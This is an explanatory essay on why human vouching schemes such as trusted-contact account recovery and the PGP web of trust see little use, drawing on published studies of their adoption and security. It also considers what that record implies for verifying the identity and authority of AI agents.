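# Why human vouching schemes are little used, and what that implies for verifying AI

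## What a vouching scheme is and how its adoption is measured

A vouching scheme is a system in which people confirm facts about others they know, and third parties act on the confirmation. The practice is much older than computers. *Fourth-Factor Authentication* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2006), an early attempt to turn vouching into a login procedure, gives two everyday examples: an employee holds a locked office door open for a familiar colleague, and a manager walks a new recruit to the badge office. Designers have since built online schemes in which friends help restore a locked account, strangers sign each other's encryption keys, or guardians approve a new key for a cryptocurrency wallet. These schemes have a reputation for low uptake, which is more accurate for some than for others.

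The record of human vouching schemes is now relevant to a newer problem, verifying AI agents. These are AI systems that take actions such as buying goods or writing to a database with limited supervision. Websites and companies that deal with them often cannot tell who sent them, and many proposals for fixing this have a person or organisation confirm facts about the agent. If people seldom vouch for one another online even when it protects them, should the verification of AI rely on vouching? The answer depends partly on who does the vouching and partly on how adoption is measured.

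### The three roles and who pays

Every vouching scheme has a person who needs vouching for, a voucher who gives confirmation, and a relying party who acts on it. Brainard and colleagues, most of them at the security company RSA, built a prototype around RSA's SecurID token, a small device that shows a new number every minute. An employee who has left her token at home telephones a colleague registered with the company as her helper. He recognises her voice, logs in with his own token and PIN, and gets a short code from the server, which he reads out to her. Within a few minutes, she enters the code with her own PIN and chooses a temporary password that lasts a day or two. Without the PIN requirement, a dishonest helper could request a code and use it to get into her account.

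The employee gets back to work, and the employer, here the relying party, avoids a call to the help desk. Vendors of password-reset products put that saving at $15 to $30 a call, though they had reason to make the figure large. The helper gets nothing except perhaps goodwill. He loses a few minutes, and if he logs in on his colleague's computer, hidden software there could record his PIN. He may also feel unable to refuse, even when he barely knows the caller. Brainard and colleagues considered using supervisors as helpers but chose peers, because the job could burden supervisors and asking them could embarrass their subordinates.

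A more recent British example deliberately gives the voucher more to lose. *How to create a vouch as evidence of someone's identity* (Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, 2026) sets rules for people who lack a passport or driving licence. In one of its examples, Sarah wants to order prescription medicine online and asks her friend Casey, an accountant, to confirm who she is. Casey qualifies because accountants are on a list of "positions of authority", along with dentists, airline pilots and others who have a reputation or a post to lose. Casey must first prove their own identity to at least a medium level of confidence, and could be convicted of a crime for a deliberately false vouch. Relatives, partners and housemates may not vouch, so the rules exclude the people who know Sarah best in favour of people who are more independent and have more to lose.

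Vouching can be quick for an honest voucher. One UK credit union lets applicants without photo ID use a referee to confirm who they are. Its help page, *Identity verification through Vouchsafe if I don't have photo ID*, says the referee's task takes about five minutes on a phone, including a check of the referee's own identity. Time alone is therefore a weak explanation for low uptake. Liability and awkwardness are harder to measure, and they fall mainly on the voucher, while the benefits go to the other two parties.

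### Keys, signatures and certificates

A colleague can recognise a person's voice, but a website dealing with a stranger needs a confirmation that it can check by machine. Most online schemes use digital signatures for this.

A signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. The check does not show whether the message is true or who holds the private key, so a thief who copies the key can sign as well as the owner.

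Something therefore has to tie the public key to a name, and a certificate does this. It is a statement, signed with somebody else's private key, that a given key belongs to a given person, company or device. A certificate is one kind of attestation, a signed statement by one party about another party, a program or a file. Checking the certificate requires the signer's public key, and trusting that key may require another certificate. The chain has to end at a key that software trusts because the software's makers built it in or delivered it by some other secure route. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* of digital identity terms calls this key a trust anchor.

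Vouching schemes differ in who may sign. In peer vouching, acquaintances sign. PGP, the email encryption program, for example, let any user sign any other user's key. In institutional attestation, an organisation signs under published rules, as the certificate authorities behind secure websites do. Identity checks on people make the same distinction. NIST distinguishes an "applicant reference", who vouches for an applicant, from a "trusted referee", whom the identity service trains to decide cases that do not fit its normal process.

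Under the British rules, only an individual may vouch, because an organisation cannot recognise a face, but a service must collect the vouch under government rules, photograph the person and keep a record. Another service may accept that record for up to six months. The rules also cap the strength of the evidence according to how thoroughly the service checked the voucher. A relying party that knows neither Sarah nor Casey can therefore give Casey's word some weight.

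### Thresholds and false identities

A single voucher may be asleep or fooled by an impostor, so many schemes set a threshold, the number of vouchers who must agree before anything happens.

Suppose an account owner can reach each contact 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the owner names three contacts and the scheme requires all three, the chance of reaching them all is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the owner names five contacts and any three will do, the chance of reaching enough of them rises to 94%, the sum of the chances of reaching exactly three (20.5%), exactly four (41.0%) and all five (32.8%).

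Spare contacts also give an impostor more people to try to fool. The table also assumes that an impostor fools each contact 10% of the time, a figure that is invented but not absurd.

| Rule | Owner succeeds | Impostor succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One contact, who must agree | 80% | 10% |
| Three of three | 51% | 0.1% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| Two of five | 99% | 8% |

Requiring three of five contacts seems to offer the best trade-off here, which helps explain why designers like such rules. But the figures depend heavily on the contacts being independent. Five relatives on the same holiday may all be out of reach, and a convincing imitation of the owner's voice may fool all of them. In the extreme case, where the contacts always succeed or fail together, every row of the table becomes 80% and 10%, and the extra contacts add nothing.

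A threshold is also a number of identities, and one person can sometimes hold many. In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence over a system. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines such attacks in peer-to-peer networks, which spread work over many computers to guard against faulty ones. An attacker who poses as a large share of those computers defeats this protection. The paper shows that without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal participants' resources are and how well participants coordinate.

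The risk from fake identities depends on who picks the vouchers. It is small when an account owner names five old friends, but large in an open scheme, where anyone may join and vouch for anyone else, because ten fake members can all vouch for an eleventh. Central certification could in theory eliminate the problem, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that someone must still check that each applicant gets only one identity, usually by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive at scale.

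### Enrolment, use and reliance

"Adoption" can mean at least three things. Enrolment is how many people sign up. Use is how many invoke the scheme when they need it. Reliance is how many relying parties act on its confirmations. A scheme can do well on one measure and badly on another, so any assessment of its adoption needs to give all three figures or state which are missing.

Low enrolment especially limits peer schemes in which both sides must join beforehand. If 10% of people enrol, independently of one another, the chance that both members of a random pair are enrolled is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Requiring several vouchers makes this worse. If a scheme requires three, an enrolled person with ten suitable friends has only about a 7% chance that enough of them are enrolled. At 50% enrolment, that chance is about 95%. Such a scheme can look useless for years and then, if it survives, become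 useful fairly quickly as enrolment grows.

Friends recruit each other rather than enrolling independently, so a scheme with 10% enrolment overall may work well inside a few tight groups and nowhere else. Some designs avoid this problem by contacting the referee only when the need arises. The credit union, for example, sends a link, so the referee doesn't have to install anything.

Use of an account recovery scheme should be measured by the share of locked-out people who tried it and got back in. Most people rarely lose access to an account, so a scheme that few people use in a given year may be working well. Facebook's Trusted Contacts, which let users name friends to help them recover an account, should be judged this way. Heavy use can even be a bad sign. Brainard and colleagues worried about "lazy vouching", in which an employee never replaces a lost token and instead calls a colleague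 every morning to vouch for them. The colleague stops paying attention, and an impostor no longer stands out.

Passkeys, which are spreading fast and involve no vouching by friends, show how enrolment and use can differ. A passkey is a private key, held on a phone or computer or in a password manager, that replaces a password. According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), which uses data from companies that offer passkeys, 93% of accounts were eligible for a passkey, 36% had one and 26% of sign-ins used one. A later survey by the same industry body (FIDO Alliance, 2026) found that 75% of people had enabled a passkey on at least one account and 49% used them regularly where available. The 36% and the 75% both measure enrolment, but the first is a share of accounts and the second a share of people, so quoting either without its unit can make adoption look low or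 high.

Institutional schemes can also miss their targets. The British government built GOV.UK Verify so that citizens could prove their identity online through commercial providers such as Barclays and the Post Office. Its designers forecast 25 million users by 2020, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* found that 3.6 million had signed up by February 2019. The providers confirmed the identity of 48% of people who completed an application, against a projected 90%. That rate excludes people who abandoned their application, and it does not show whether those who were confirmed could then use the service they wanted. Only 19 government services used Verify, although planners had expected 46 by March 2018, and people could still reach at least 11 of the 19 by another online route. Verify did not require users to ask a friend to vouch for them, so reluctance to ask cannot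 explain its shortfall. This is a reason for caution before blaming low uptake elsewhere on peer vouching itself.

### What there is to verify about an AI agent

A person who vouches for a friend usually confirms only that the friend is who they claim to be. With an AI agent, a relying party may need to know which agent is acting, who authorised it, and where its output came from. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) groups the agent's identity and authority into one layer, which a relying party should be able to check when dealing with the agent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want much the same information to remain available afterwards, so that investigators can trace an action to the agent responsible.

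Even identifying which agent is involved is complicated. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent configured from it, the process running on a particular machine, and the authority that a person or organisation has given it. Two companies can run the same model with different instructions, and one company can run thousands of copies of the same agent. A count of human vouchers is meaningful because people cannot copy themselves. Agents are easy to copy, so a scheme in which they vouched for each other would be especially vulnerable to the Sybil problem. The paper cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

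Authority is separate from identity because a correctly identified agent may still be exceeding its instructions. Granting limited authority to an agent, whether the grant comes from a person or another agent, is usually called delegation. Many people currently skip it. Fisher and Galluzzo, in NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), describe users who give an agent their own passwords, so a shop or bank struggles to tell the agent from the customer. They expect consumers to keep doing this unless the secure method is also easy.

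*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project on identity and delegation that starts inside companies and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Starting there is practical because an employer that issues credentials to its own agents and checks them on its own systems is both voucher and relying party, so it bears the burden of vouching and also gets the benefit. When an unknown agent visits an online shop, one party bears the burden and another gets the benefit, much as happened with the helper who had the SecurID token.

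Provenance is a record of where content or software came from and how it was changed. A valid record can show that a particular company's tool produced an image without showing that the image is accurate, just as a vouch under the British rules does not guarantee character. Bengio and colleagues, writing about image-based abuse, identify standardisation and adoption, ahead of the underlying science, as the main barrier to labelling content with metadata. A camera or an image generator can attach such a label to every file it makes, which would give near-perfect enrolment, but the label protects nobody if websites strip it out or viewers never look at it.

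## Recovering an online account through trusted contacts

The helper scheme that Brainard and colleagues built for lost SecurID tokens suited a workplace. The helper and the person who had lost the token had accounts with the same employer, and a help desk was available if the helper did not answer. Microsoft had long let its own staff do something similar, with a manager or co-worker requesting a temporary password for an employee who had forgotten theirs. Account recovery is harder for a public email service because its customers have no manager who knows them, and an intruder could often find out the details that support staff can ask about, such as the names of mail folders.

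In 2009 Schechter, Egelman and Reeder adapted the idea to Windows Live ID, the login for Hotmail and other Microsoft services. They knew of no usability results for the RSA prototype. Their paper, *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know*, reports three experiments, which were the first on any system of this kind.

### Microsoft's trial

The account owner named four trusted contacts in advance and needed codes from three of them to reset a password. The contacts needed only email addresses, not Microsoft accounts. After a lockout, the owner telephoned or visited a contact, who went to the recovery page and entered their own email address and the owner's. The system then emailed the contact a link, with a warning not to forward it. The link opened a page that asked why the contact wanted a code and listed the answers most typical of fraud first. Anyone who picked one of those saw a warning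 but could continue. The contact then typed their name under a promise that the answer was true, and received a six-character code to pass on. Once one contact had a code, the system emailed the others so that they could call the owner.

The recovery page looked like a working part of Windows Live, although the public could not sign up for it. The researchers did not tell the contacts that anyone had named them, because they feared the contacts would ask about the system, learn that it was a prototype and stop behaving naturally.

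The first experiment measured whether owners could get back into their accounts. Forty-three Hotmail users had each listed four contacts in the spring of 2008. That September the researchers invited them to collect three codes, and offered gift cards of up to $50 to the fastest to imitate the urgency of a real lockout. Nineteen people reached at least one contact, and 17 of those (89%) obtained all three codes. This compares well with security questions, since people remembered 80% of their answers in the best results then available.

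The 24 people who never reached a contact matter as much for adoption. Thirteen never opened the instructions and four more never replied, which may only mean that they ignored an email about a study. The other seven are more informative: two could not remember their contacts and did not look them up, two were too busy to start, two tried but never managed to speak to anyone, and one feared that her contacts would suspect a virus. One of the two who never spoke to anyone complained that the task would take "an evening to call everyone". Of the 30 people who opened the instructions, 57% recovered access. Someone locked out of years of email would presumably try harder than someone trying to earn a gift card, so the real success rate may well lie between 57% and 89%.

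Two people reached a contact but still failed to recover their accounts. One had supplied invalid email addresses. The other had asked by text message, which is easy to forge, and two of her contacts followed the system's advice and refused, as the security design intended.

Eight of the 17 successful participants finished in under 100 minutes and 12 within a day, which is respectable for a last resort. Of the 18 people who obtained at least two codes, 13 had to look up who their contacts were, even though they had named them only four to six months earlier and looking them up incurred a two-hour penalty in the contest. A usable system would have to remind owners whom they had chosen, and the same reminder could help an attacker.

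### Fooling the contacts

For the second experiment, 15 Hotmail users came to a laboratory, listed people they might choose as contacts and opened new email accounts in their own names. From these accounts they sent form letters that the researchers had written with Dan Kaminsky, a well-known hacker. One letter asked for a code and advised the recipient to tell the website that they were on the phone with the sender. The other asked the recipient to forward the system's email. An impostor who knew only a name and a few addresses could have sent the same letters. Of the 89 recipients whose response the researchers could establish, four sent what an attacker would need, 52 contacted the real owner by another route, and 33 apparently did nothing.

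Those 52 replies provide much of the protection, because an owner who hears of an attack can stop it. An attacker must collect three codes from four contacts before anyone raises the alarm. Suppose each contact sends a code with probability *c* and ignores the email with probability *d*. The attack succeeds with probability *c*³(1 + 3*d*), because either the first three contacts all send codes, or one of the first three ignores the email and the other three contacts send codes. With *c* at 4/89 and *d* at 33/89, the result is 0.019%, or about one account in 5,000. The estimate rests on only four successes and treats one person's friends as independent, so only its rough size is meaningful.

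Telephone calls worked far better. In the third experiment, nine pairs, nearly all of them couples, relatives or friends of at least five years, called each other's contacts and tried to get a code. They succeeded in 19 of 42 calls (45%). The callers attributed only five of the failures to unwillingness. Fourteen contacts were unable to provide a code, and four were too confused by the request. At a 45% success rate, a caller who tried all four contacts would collect three codes about a quarter of the time, assuming the contacts acted independently and none alerted the owner.

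Schechter and colleagues regarded these callers as a worst case, since few attackers know a victim so well. But an estranged partner is a realistic attacker, and is also likely to guess whom the owner named. The researchers concluded that the system was not ready for release. They proposed that contacts agree to the role by answering an email, which would also teach them what a genuine request looked like. But an intruder in a contact's mailbox could find that email and learn whose accounts the contact could help to open.

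### Facebook's Trusted Friends and Trusted Contacts

Facebook was better placed than Microsoft to run such a scheme because its users had already listed their friends. Those friends also had accounts, so nobody had to persuade a contact to join a new service.

Facebook launched Trusted Friends in October 2011. Markert, Golla and colleagues report in *A Comparative Long-Term Study of Fallback Authentication* that it let users choose their helpers from a list of active friends after they had lost access. Users therefore had nothing to prepare. But an attacker could befriend the victim from several fake accounts, start a recovery and pick those accounts as the helpers, which amounts to a small Sybil attack. In May 2013 Facebook replaced Trusted Friends with Trusted Contacts, which limited the choice of friends to prevent this.

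Gong and Wang (2014), in *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications*, describe how the new version worked:

1. While still logged in, the user chose three to five friends.
2. After a lockout, the user asked Facebook to recover the account and typed in the name of one contact. If the name was right, Facebook displayed the others.
3. Facebook gave the user a web address to send to the contacts.
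4. Each contact logged in, opened the address and received a code to pass on.
5. Three codes allowed the user to set a new password.

The second step reduced the problem of forgetting seen in Microsoft's trial, because users had to remember only one friend. It also let an attacker with a copy of the victim's friend list try to guess that friend. Facebook allowed about ten guesses in a short period, but a patient attacker could come back later and guess again.

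Facebook ran Trusted Contacts for about nine years, until 2022, but seems never to have disclosed how many people named contacts or how many recovered their accounts through them. The long run suggests that some people used the feature, though large companies do leave neglected features running. Low uptake is plausible, but it is only a guess.

The reason for the closure is also guesswork. In *SoK*, a review of login and recovery methods, Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024) note that Facebook never officially gave one and suggest that a 2017 scam may have contributed. A scammer who had taken over one account wrote to the owner's friends, posing as the owner, and asked each one to help with a recovery by following a link and sending back a code. The link started a password reset for the friend's own account, and the code let the scammer take over that account as well.

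This trick could work even if neither the victim nor the friend had enrolled in Trusted Contacts, as long as people believed that a friend might reasonably ask them for a code. The feature could therefore harm people who had never used it, which would be a good reason to close it. But the closure came five years after the scam, and low use or the cost of support could explain it just as well.

### How one break-in leads to others

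Trusted contacts make each person's account security depend on other people's, whereas a carelessly chosen password mostly endangers the person who chose it. An attacker who controls the accounts of three of Alice's contacts can take over her account, which may then help the attacker take over the accounts of several people who chose her as a contact. Gong and Wang called this a forest fire attack and simulated it on friendship data from Flickr, Google+ and Twitter.

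In each round of the simulation, the attacker tries every account not yet taken. The attacker always gets a code from a contact whose account they already control, and has a 5% chance of getting one from any other contact, roughly the rate at which Microsoft's forged emails had worked. If recovery takes three codes from five contacts, an account with no compromised contacts has about a 0.1% chance of being taken in a given round. The chance rises to 14% with two compromised contacts and 100% with three.

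The attacker started with 1,000 stolen accounts and had ten rounds. Gong and Wang assumed that everyone with at least ten friends had enrolled and that nobody regained a stolen account. The table shows a particularly bad case, in which users chose as contacts the friends they had the most friends in common with, and the attacker began with the accounts that served as contacts for the most people.

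| Network | Enrolled accounts | Accounts taken | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 233,067 | about 190,000 | 82% |
| Google+ | 3,144,370 | about 660,000 | 21% |
| Twitter | 4,540,483 | about 3,760,000 | 83% |

An attacker that started from random accounts did less damage, but on Twitter it still took 65 to 80 times as many accounts as it started with. In some of the bad cases on Flickr, an attacker that sent no forged messages took only 20% to 25% fewer accounts.

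The provider can reduce these losses fairly easily. When Gong and Wang spread the role of contact more evenly, so that few people served many friends, the number of accounts taken on Twitter fell by a factor of 53. Requiring four codes instead of three cut the losses by roughly another factor of ten, but made recovery somewhat harder for honest owners. Losses also fell about tenfold when owners regained 40% of the stolen accounts in each round.

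These are simulations. Gong and Wang left tests on Facebook itself to later work, and they did not know how real users picked their contacts. But the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously. They point out that the scheme is safer the fewer people use it, because an attack spreads from compromised accounts to the accounts they can help recover. A company that had raised enrolment in trusted contacts would also have raised the damage that a single large attack could do.

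### Asking, helping and waiting

People may rarely use trusted contacts because they dislike asking their friends for this kind of help. Guo, Campbell and colleagues come closest to testing this explanation in *Effect of Mood, Location, Trust, and Presence of Others*. For four weeks they sent text messages at random times of day to 30 people in the United States, most of them under 30. In some messages they asked whether the person would, at that moment, start a video call to have someone confirm their identity so they could regain access to an app. In others they asked whether the person would take such a call to help somebody else. Each participant belonged to a group of six that included both acquaintances and strangers.

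Participants who answered agreed to help 49% of the time and to ask for help 40% of the time. If every unanswered message counts as a refusal, the figures drop to 33% and 23%. Participants were more likely to help someone they already knew, agreeing 63% of the time, compared with 42% for a stranger. When they agreed to ask for help, they chose someone they knew 87% of the time.

Most refusals happened because the person was busy, and only 1% to 2% were due to distrust. People gave "I don't want to" as the reason for 20% of their refusals to ask but only 9% of their refusals to help, which fits the idea that asking is more uncomfortable than helping. The sensitivity of the app made no significant difference to whether people would ask.

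An important weakness of the study is that nobody was locked out and no calls took place. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, a person who has really lost access can choose a convenient moment to ask. That person also has a strong reason to get over any embarrassment, whereas the helper has no control over when the call comes. Real owners may therefore be more willing to ask than these figures suggest. The figures for helpers look more realistic, or may even overstate their willingness, since agreeing to an imaginary call takes no effort.

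Delay is a better documented problem than embarrassment. In the winter of 2017–18, Markert and colleagues ran a four-week pilot with 74 students. They told the students that the study was about mental rotation puzzles. Each student had to set up one of four recovery methods when creating an account and use it later. Those in the trusted-contact group named three people and needed codes from two of them.

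| Method | Students who quit at sign-up | Completed recovery | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link by email | 0 | all | 34 seconds |
| Code by text message | 1 | 11 of 12 | 98 seconds |
| Security questions | 4 | 11 of 12 | 16 minutes |
| Trusted contacts | 7 | 9 of 12 | about 7 hours |

The groups were small, and a couple of slow cases raised the averages for security questions and trusted contacts. Even so, a gap between half a minute and seven hours is hard to attribute to chance. Enrolment also seems to be a problem, before anyone has to ask a contact for help. Seven of the 12 students who quit during sign-up did so when asked to name three friends to a website they had only just come across.

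Some students entered three of their own email addresses instead of their friends', which turned the scheme into a clumsy form of email recovery. Their resets took about three hours on average, compared with 14 hours for the students who had named other people. Markert and colleagues therefore planned to email contacts at enrolment in the full study, although this would detect only addresses that did not exist.

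The full study, *A Comparative Long-Term Study of Fallback Authentication Schemes* (Lassak, Markert and colleagues, 2024), tested the same four methods over 18 months, a more realistic interval because people often need to recover an account a year or more after setting it up. As in the pilot, users preferred email and text messages, while trusted contacts and security questions produced fewer successful resets and were less convenient. Blessing and colleagues interpret this and earlier experiments more favorably for trusted contacts. They attribute the failures to delays and expired requests, probably because the accounts were worth little to the participants, rather than to difficulty understanding what to do.

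Trusted contacts seem workable, but websites have little reason to offer them, and users have little reason to call three friends, when a link sent by email will do. When Blessing and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, none of the 100 most popular websites offered them for general account recovery. Trusted contacts are best compared with the other recovery methods that remain when email and text messages don't help.

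### When the provider cannot open the account

Email recovery cannot restore access to the email account itself if the owner has no other address. End-to-end encryption creates a newer and larger problem, because only the user's devices hold the keys and the company storing the data cannot read it. If the user loses both the devices and the password, the company may be able to restore the login but not the user's encrypted photographs. Apple introduced this encryption for most iCloud data in late 2022 but left it off by default, citing the risk that people would permanently lose their data.

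Because of passkeys, the problem now also affects people who never chose encrypted storage. People had set up passkeys on over 400 million Google accounts by May 2024, and Apple and Google keep encrypted backups of passkeys. Recovering that backup can restore access to many other accounts.

The usual safeguard is a recovery code, a long random string that the user must keep somewhere safe. Blessing and colleagues examined 14 encrypted storage, email and messaging services and found that 11 offered or required one. People are not good at keeping these codes safe. In a survey of 281 users of Tutanota, an encrypted email service, fewer than 15% had saved the code in more than one place, and about 12% believed the company could restore their access if they lost it. These were customers of a specialist privacy service, so the general public would probably do worse.

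Blessing and colleagues argue that trusted contacts deserve another look in this setting. Friends can still help after a house fire destroys every device and paper record, and hours of phone calls are tolerable once in several years if the alternative is losing everything. However, only two of the 14 services offered recovery through other people. One was PreVeil, an encrypted email and storage service mainly for businesses. It splits the user's key into pieces and gives them to several contacts, typically so that any two of three can rebuild it. Some cryptocurrency wallets use guardians in a similar way. These contacts do more than vouch, because together they hold the means of recovery. At Facebook, the company held the power to reset the password and used the codes to decide whether to do so.

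The other service was Apple's iCloud. The owner names a friend or relative who also uses iCloud, and that person can generate a short code that helps the owner back in. Because the owner needs to call only one contact, there is much less of the waiting that made the scheme fail in experiments, but a single dishonest or gullible contact is now enough to give an attacker the code. Apple compensates with extra security questions and, apparently, a delay before restoring access. It tells owners not to use their devices during the delay, since activity on them would indicate that the real owner is not locked out.

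These precautions work better against strangers than against the contact. Someone close enough for the role can probably answer the security questions, and could pose as the owner knowing little more than the account's email address. The delay protects only an owner who is alive and paying attention. After the owner dies, a relative who wanted the family photographs could also find years of private messages. Requiring several contacts to agree would reduce this risk, but it would bring back some of the waiting.

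Blessing and colleagues reply that encrypted storage with fairly easy recovery is still more secure than ordinary storage, where the company can read everything. That is true for people who worry about the company, or about hackers and governments that might reach their data through it. For someone mainly worried about a controlling partner, the choice of contact matters more than the encryption.

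Google followed in October 2025 with Recovery Contacts, which lets the owner of an ordinary Google account name friends or relatives to help confirm the owner's identity after a lockout. Two of the world's largest account providers have thus adopted the method within a few years of Facebook dropping it. Their decisions to offer it are evidence only that they rely on it, and neither seems to have published figures on how many people have named a contact or recovered an account through one.

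There has been little recent research on vouching. Blessing and colleagues collected 245 papers on login and recovery published since 2012, and only seven dealt with vouching or other uses of a person's social circle.

### Voices that AI can copy

All these schemes depend on the contact being able to recognise the account owner. Microsoft's system steered owners away from email and text messages and towards the telephone, where the contact would know their voice. As recently as 2016, researchers treated a telephone call as sufficient identification for this kind of recovery. Blessing and colleagues worry that AI-generated speech and video have undermined that assumption, and cite a series of real scams that used cloned voices.

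Account recovery suits such a scam especially well. A call from an unknown number would normally make people suspicious, but somebody who has lost a phone has to call from one. People also expect the caller to sound flustered and hurried. Guo and colleagues proposed video calls, which would once have been a natural improvement on the telephone, but these can now be faked too.

Nobody appears to have repeated Microsoft's telephone experiment with cloned voices, so it is unclear how often such calls would succeed. In Gong and Wang's simulations, losses rose steeply once about 20% of attempts to fool a contact succeeded, and above roughly 30% the attacker took almost every enrolled account, even when the role of contact was spread evenly among users. Forged emails had succeeded about 5% of the time. Calls from spouses and old friends had succeeded 45% of the time, but such callers are few and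 each can target only a handful of people. Cheap voice cloning could let strangers make convincing calls in large numbers. If close to 45% of those calls succeeded, requiring three contacts would offer little protection.

A delay like Apple's holds up better because nobody has to judge a voice. However, it only works if the owner notices that somebody has started a recovery, and Blessing and colleagues cite research showing that people often fail to recognise or respond to notifications about logins to their own accounts.

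## The PGP web of trust

When friends help restore a Facebook or Google account, the company decides whether their answers are good enough. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Its users vouched for each other's encryption keys, and each user's own software, rather than a company, determined which vouches to accept.

PGP encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. Senders can easily find public keys on key servers, which are volunteer-run public directories that have traditionally let anyone upload a key under any name. An eavesdropper can therefore upload a key under someone else's name and email address. If a sender uses that key, the eavesdropper can decrypt the message.

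To prevent this, PGP relied on its users' signatures instead of certificate authorities, and the resulting network became known as the web of trust. An authority could take part only as another signer.

### How the software decides

Before signing a key, a careful signer meets the owner, looks at an identity document and checks the key's fingerprint, a short string computed from the key. Enthusiasts held key-signing parties, often at conferences, to do this for many keys at once.

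Each user also rates how carefully other people check keys before signing them. The rating is full, marginal or none, and it stays on the user's own computer. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes how GnuPG, the most widespread program in the PGP family, uses these ratings by default. GnuPG accepts a stranger's key if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it. The signers' own keys must have passed the same test, unless the user has checked them personally, and the chain from the user to the stranger can have at most five steps. The original PGP needed only two marginally trusted signers but allowed at most four steps, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, an early survey by Neal McBurnett.

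Suppose Nadia, a journalist, wants to write to Viktor, whom she has never met. She has compared fingerprints with her colleague Tom and signed his key. She knows he is careful when checking keys, so she has given him full trust. Tom has met Viktor and signed his key. Nadia's software finds the chain from her to Tom to Viktor and accepts Viktor's key.

Viktor then suggests that Nadia talk to Ines, whose key he has signed. The software accepts that Viktor's key is his, but this time it ignores his signature because Nadia has never rated how well he checks other people's keys. If she gives him marginal trust, she still needs two more marginally trusted people who have signed Ines's key. If she gives him full trust, the software accepts Ines's key at once, but Nadia is then relying on the judgement of a man she has never met.

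The rule protects well against Sybil attacks. An impostor can create a thousand false identities and have them all sign a fake key for Ines, but their signatures don't count unless Nadia has rated those identities as trustworthy. Ulrich and colleagues considered such an attack unlikely to work for this reason. But the protection depends on Nadia rating people by hand, which makes the system demanding, because she can judge Tom but can hardly judge the fourth person along a chain.

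### Two meanings of trust

The example depends on the difference between confirming that a key is Viktor's and trusting Viktor to check other people's keys. PGP's vocabulary made this difference easy to miss. PGP 5.0, from the late 1990s, displayed the two as ratings beside each key, called "validity" and "trust".

Whitten and Tygar (1999) warned in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* that users would give "validity" and "trust" their own meanings. Only users who read the manual carefully would learn that the program calculated validity automatically from the trust ratings. Someone who marked a friend as trusted simply because she was a friend would make the program accept her signatures as evidence that strangers' keys were valid.

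Whitten and Tygar based this warning on their inspection of the program. Their user test suggests that many people never got far enough to be confused. Of the eight participants who downloaded other people's keys, only three wondered aloud whether the keys were genuine. One noticed that the same person had signed them all and found this reassuring, which is roughly how the web of trust should work. Another became very distressed at not knowing and got no further. None of the three used the validity and trust labels.

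Specialists have not settled on one meaning of "trust" either. Ulrich and colleagues use the word both for a signer's carefulness and for confidence in a key. In *Encryption for the masses*, Braun and Oostveen (2018) describe it as verification of a key rather than trust in a person.

### How far the signatures reached

In January 1996, about a third of the keys McBurnett counted had a signature from at least one other key. The share seems to have fallen as PGP spread. Ulrich and colleagues analysed a December 2009 copy of the key servers' database, which held 2,725,504 keys. About 2.16 million of them were not expired, revoked or defective, and only 325,410 of those, or 15%, had given or received a valid signature.

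Even a signed key may be of little use if its signatures don't connect it to many other keys. The largest group in which chains of signatures led from every key to every other had 44,952 keys. That was 14% of the keys with signatures and less than 2% of all keys on the servers. Someone with a key in this group could also find chains to about 92,000 keys outside it. Most people outside the group could check very few keys.

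Many chains inside the core were too long for GnuPG to accept. The average distance between two keys was just over six steps, above GnuPG's limit of five. The best-placed key could reach 40,100 others within that limit, while three-quarters of the keys in the core could reach 30,500 or fewer. These figures are upper bounds, because the database records signatures but not people's private trust ratings. Most keys in the core also had only one or two signatures, so GnuPG could not validate them by combining three marginally trusted signers.

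The core did have strengths. Ulrich and colleagues had to delete 14,000 of its keys at random before it shrank by half. Its clusters partly matched national and organisational email domains, which suggests that they reflected who knew whom. Within such a cluster, chains are short and people can judge the signers, so the system probably worked quite well for active members.

Three organisations had also signed keys in bulk, and their record shows why signing people up is not enough. The German publisher Heise had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them were in the core. Its customers had obtained Heise's signature, but most had not exchanged signatures with anyone in the core. When Ulrich and colleagues removed all three organisations' keys, the core still had 42,455 members, so individuals' signatures were keeping it connected.

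Signing was no more common a few years later. Braun and Oostveen examined 4.27 million keys from May 2016 and found that about 600,000, or 14%, carried another key's signature, and around 400,000 had signed another key. (Their paper gives 12% instead of 14% in one place, apparently because they divided by the number of signatures instead of the number of keys.)

Later totals are harder to interpret. *An Analysis of 5 Million OpenPGP Keys* (Schacht and Kieseberg, 2020) counted 5,499,675 keys in June 2019, but at least 113,000 of these were spam. A research project had also generated imitations of the core's keys and of the signatures between them. Almost two million signatures were set to expire after 14 days, the period used by an automated service that signs a key once its owner answers an email. The raw number of signatures in 2019 is therefore a poor measure of how often people vouched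 for each other.

### Few people encrypt, and few of those sign keys

Hardly anyone encrypts email, and someone who has never used PGP has had no occasion to sign a key. Reuter, Boudaoud and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Email*, found that more than 60% of the email users they studied did not know such encryption existed. The size of the core therefore doesn't prove that people won't vouch for each other.

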